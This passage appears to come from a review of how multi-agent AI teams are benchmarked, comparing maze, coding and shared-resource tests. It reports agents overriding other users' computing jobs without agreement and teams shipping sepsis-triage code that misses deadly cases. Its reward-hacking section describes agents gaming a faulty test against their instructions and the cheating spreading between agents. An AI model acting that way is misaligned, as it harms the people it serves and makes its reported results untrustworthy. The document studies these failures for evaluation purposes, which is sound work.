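### One ability or several

Davidson and colleagues conclude that collaboration is a distinct ability that current training doesn't reliably produce. They also describe the gap in mazes as a lower bound and expect it to be wider in real work. GPT-5's results fit this well, with almost no gap on 6×6 mazes and a 20-point gap on CooperBench.

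GPT-4.1 mini is an exception. Its pairs finished one maze in a hundred, but in the planning tasks its teams divided up jobs better than a lone copy did. The maze result may overstate the gap for work where teams can repair a mistake, as most real teams can, because one wrong step ends the maze game.

It therefore seems wrong to score collaboration as a single ability. A pair of agents has to name things consistently, choose which facts to send, read messages in time and do what it agreed to. A model can be good at some of these and bad at others, and benchmarks weight them differently. For now, a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Running the same models on mazes, shared code and hidden profiles, with a solo baseline for each, would show whether models with a large gap between solo and paired scores on one test also have large gaps on the others.

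### Partners who want different things

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people, including when their interests differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, which is cooperation that harms others.

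Split mazes and CooperBench test only for miscoordination, because both agents succeed or fail together. A high score shows that a pair can cooperate when neither agent has a reason not to. It doesn't show that an agent would keep a promise that had become disadvantageous, or give up something its own user wanted. A low score isn't evidence that agents are selfish.

ParallACT comes a little closer, because its agents serve different developers. But every pair of requests has a joint solution that requires neither developer to give anything up, so the agents' interests aren't really opposed.

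In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, users do compete. In one scenario, four researchers share a computing budget overnight. Their 92 jobs need 288 million tokens, but only 100 million are available. Each researcher's agent has information on how important that researcher's jobs are, and it can start, shrink or stop jobs on the shared system. The team's score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible value.

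Across 25 such scenarios with 4 to 16 users, teams of Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents did nothing, so selfishness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the teams' lower scores. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action on the jobs, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size.

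Some agents did act against other users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without agreement an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Another model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's. Runs with these takeovers usually had higher scores than other runs of the same scenario, so a test that reported only the total value would have rewarded agents for overriding other users.

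The solo baseline also means something different here, because the gap between solo and group performance reflects both poor coordination and a real conflict of interest. A single agent that serves everyone has no such conflict, but an agent that serves one researcher may be doing its job when it holds out for that person's work, even if the group loses. The merge-queue experiment suggests that the conflict was fairly mild, because agents mostly gave way once they knew whose work came first.

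A cleaner test would give the same agents the same job twice, once with a shared goal and once with separate goals. Agents that succeed only with the shared goal are probably able to cooperate but unwilling to. Split mazes could be adapted for this by giving each agent its own goal cell and a score for reaching it. The existing results would then serve as the control.

### Teams that deliver working software and behave badly

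*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared lone agents with teams on jobs where safety conflicts with cost or popularity. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

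No program can do both. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, that costs

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

If the agents stay within the budget, they can give at most 14 treatments, which would catch no more than half of the cases. They therefore have to choose how many deaths to accept in order to spend less.

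Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the coders couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

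In a second job, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview's safety score fell the least, by three points, while the other models' scores fell by 12 to 17. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one job predicts how its teams will behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and noticed harm less often. When they did notice harm, they were less likely to fix it, because it usually lay outside their own part of the program. Averaged over the models, lone agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Among runs with similar testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was about four points. This is a correlation, and the pattern was weaker for the news program, where these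 behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Group chats and code reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This brought teams back to the level of lone agents on the sepsis job, but left Opus 4.6 teams eight points short of that level on the news job.

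The study covers only Claude models. Because the two goals conflict, the lone agent's choice is a reference point, not a correct answer. But the result matters for interpreting the coding benchmarks, because the teams' programs ran and would have passed a test of whether the parts fit together.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a more direct kind of misbehaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

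When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions rather than to teamwork itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who didn't read it cheated in four of 68.

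Seeing a teammate's work had a much clearer effect. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the team's record still cheated. This may be partly because the record showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating didn't always carry over from one problem to the next.

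The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a faulty test, so the percentages don't measure how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

The cheating spread because agents looked at what a teammate had done and built on it, which collaboration tests also reward. Agents in CooperBench often failed because they did not do this. Training agents to make better use of their partners' work could therefore improve joint success but also spread cheating, unless the agents also learn to judge that work. CooperBench hides its tests from the agents, which would make it hard to pass by this kind of cheating, but coding agents in practical use can often see the tests.

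### What a sound test should report

The table compares four benchmarks on the information needed to interpret a team's score. Paliskara and colleagues call their computing-budget, clinic and personal-assistant scenarios MAMUBench.

| | Maze test | CooperBench | ParallACT | MAMUBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched solo runs | Mostly, but with a review step and different advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, one agent for all users |
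| Solo runs with split information | Yes | No | No, but some pairs know both requests | In the clinic only |
| Mixed partners | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost | Number and length of messages | Share of actions spent on messages | Tokens for each arrangement | Tokens for a full run |
| Process as well as outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human pairs | No | Yes, since October 2026 | No | No |
| Reruns on newer models | Only a variant with harsher rules | Yes, mostly with other harnesses | Not yet | Not yet |

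None of the four tests meets every requirement. The maze test has the best baselines and the only mixed pairs, but its models are the oldest. CooperBench has the human comparison and the most reruns, but it lacks a lone agent working under the same restrictions as a pair. ParallACT is the most informative about cost. HiddenBench, which is not in the table, is useful because it measured people both in groups and with all the facts, which few of these tests do.

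CooperBench could test pairs of different models without new features. Khatua and colleagues note that its existing pools would give two different models twice as many tasks as two copies of the same model, since either model can take either feature. The missing lone-agent runs could also use the existing tasks.

The larger tests are harder to rerun. Running a team of Opus 5 agents through MAMUBench's 74 scenarios once takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and Paliskara and colleagues say that most researchers can't afford such experiments. Running a small fixed set of tasks on each new model, with both the original harness and the best current one, would cost far less and would also show whether a better score came from the model or from the software around it.
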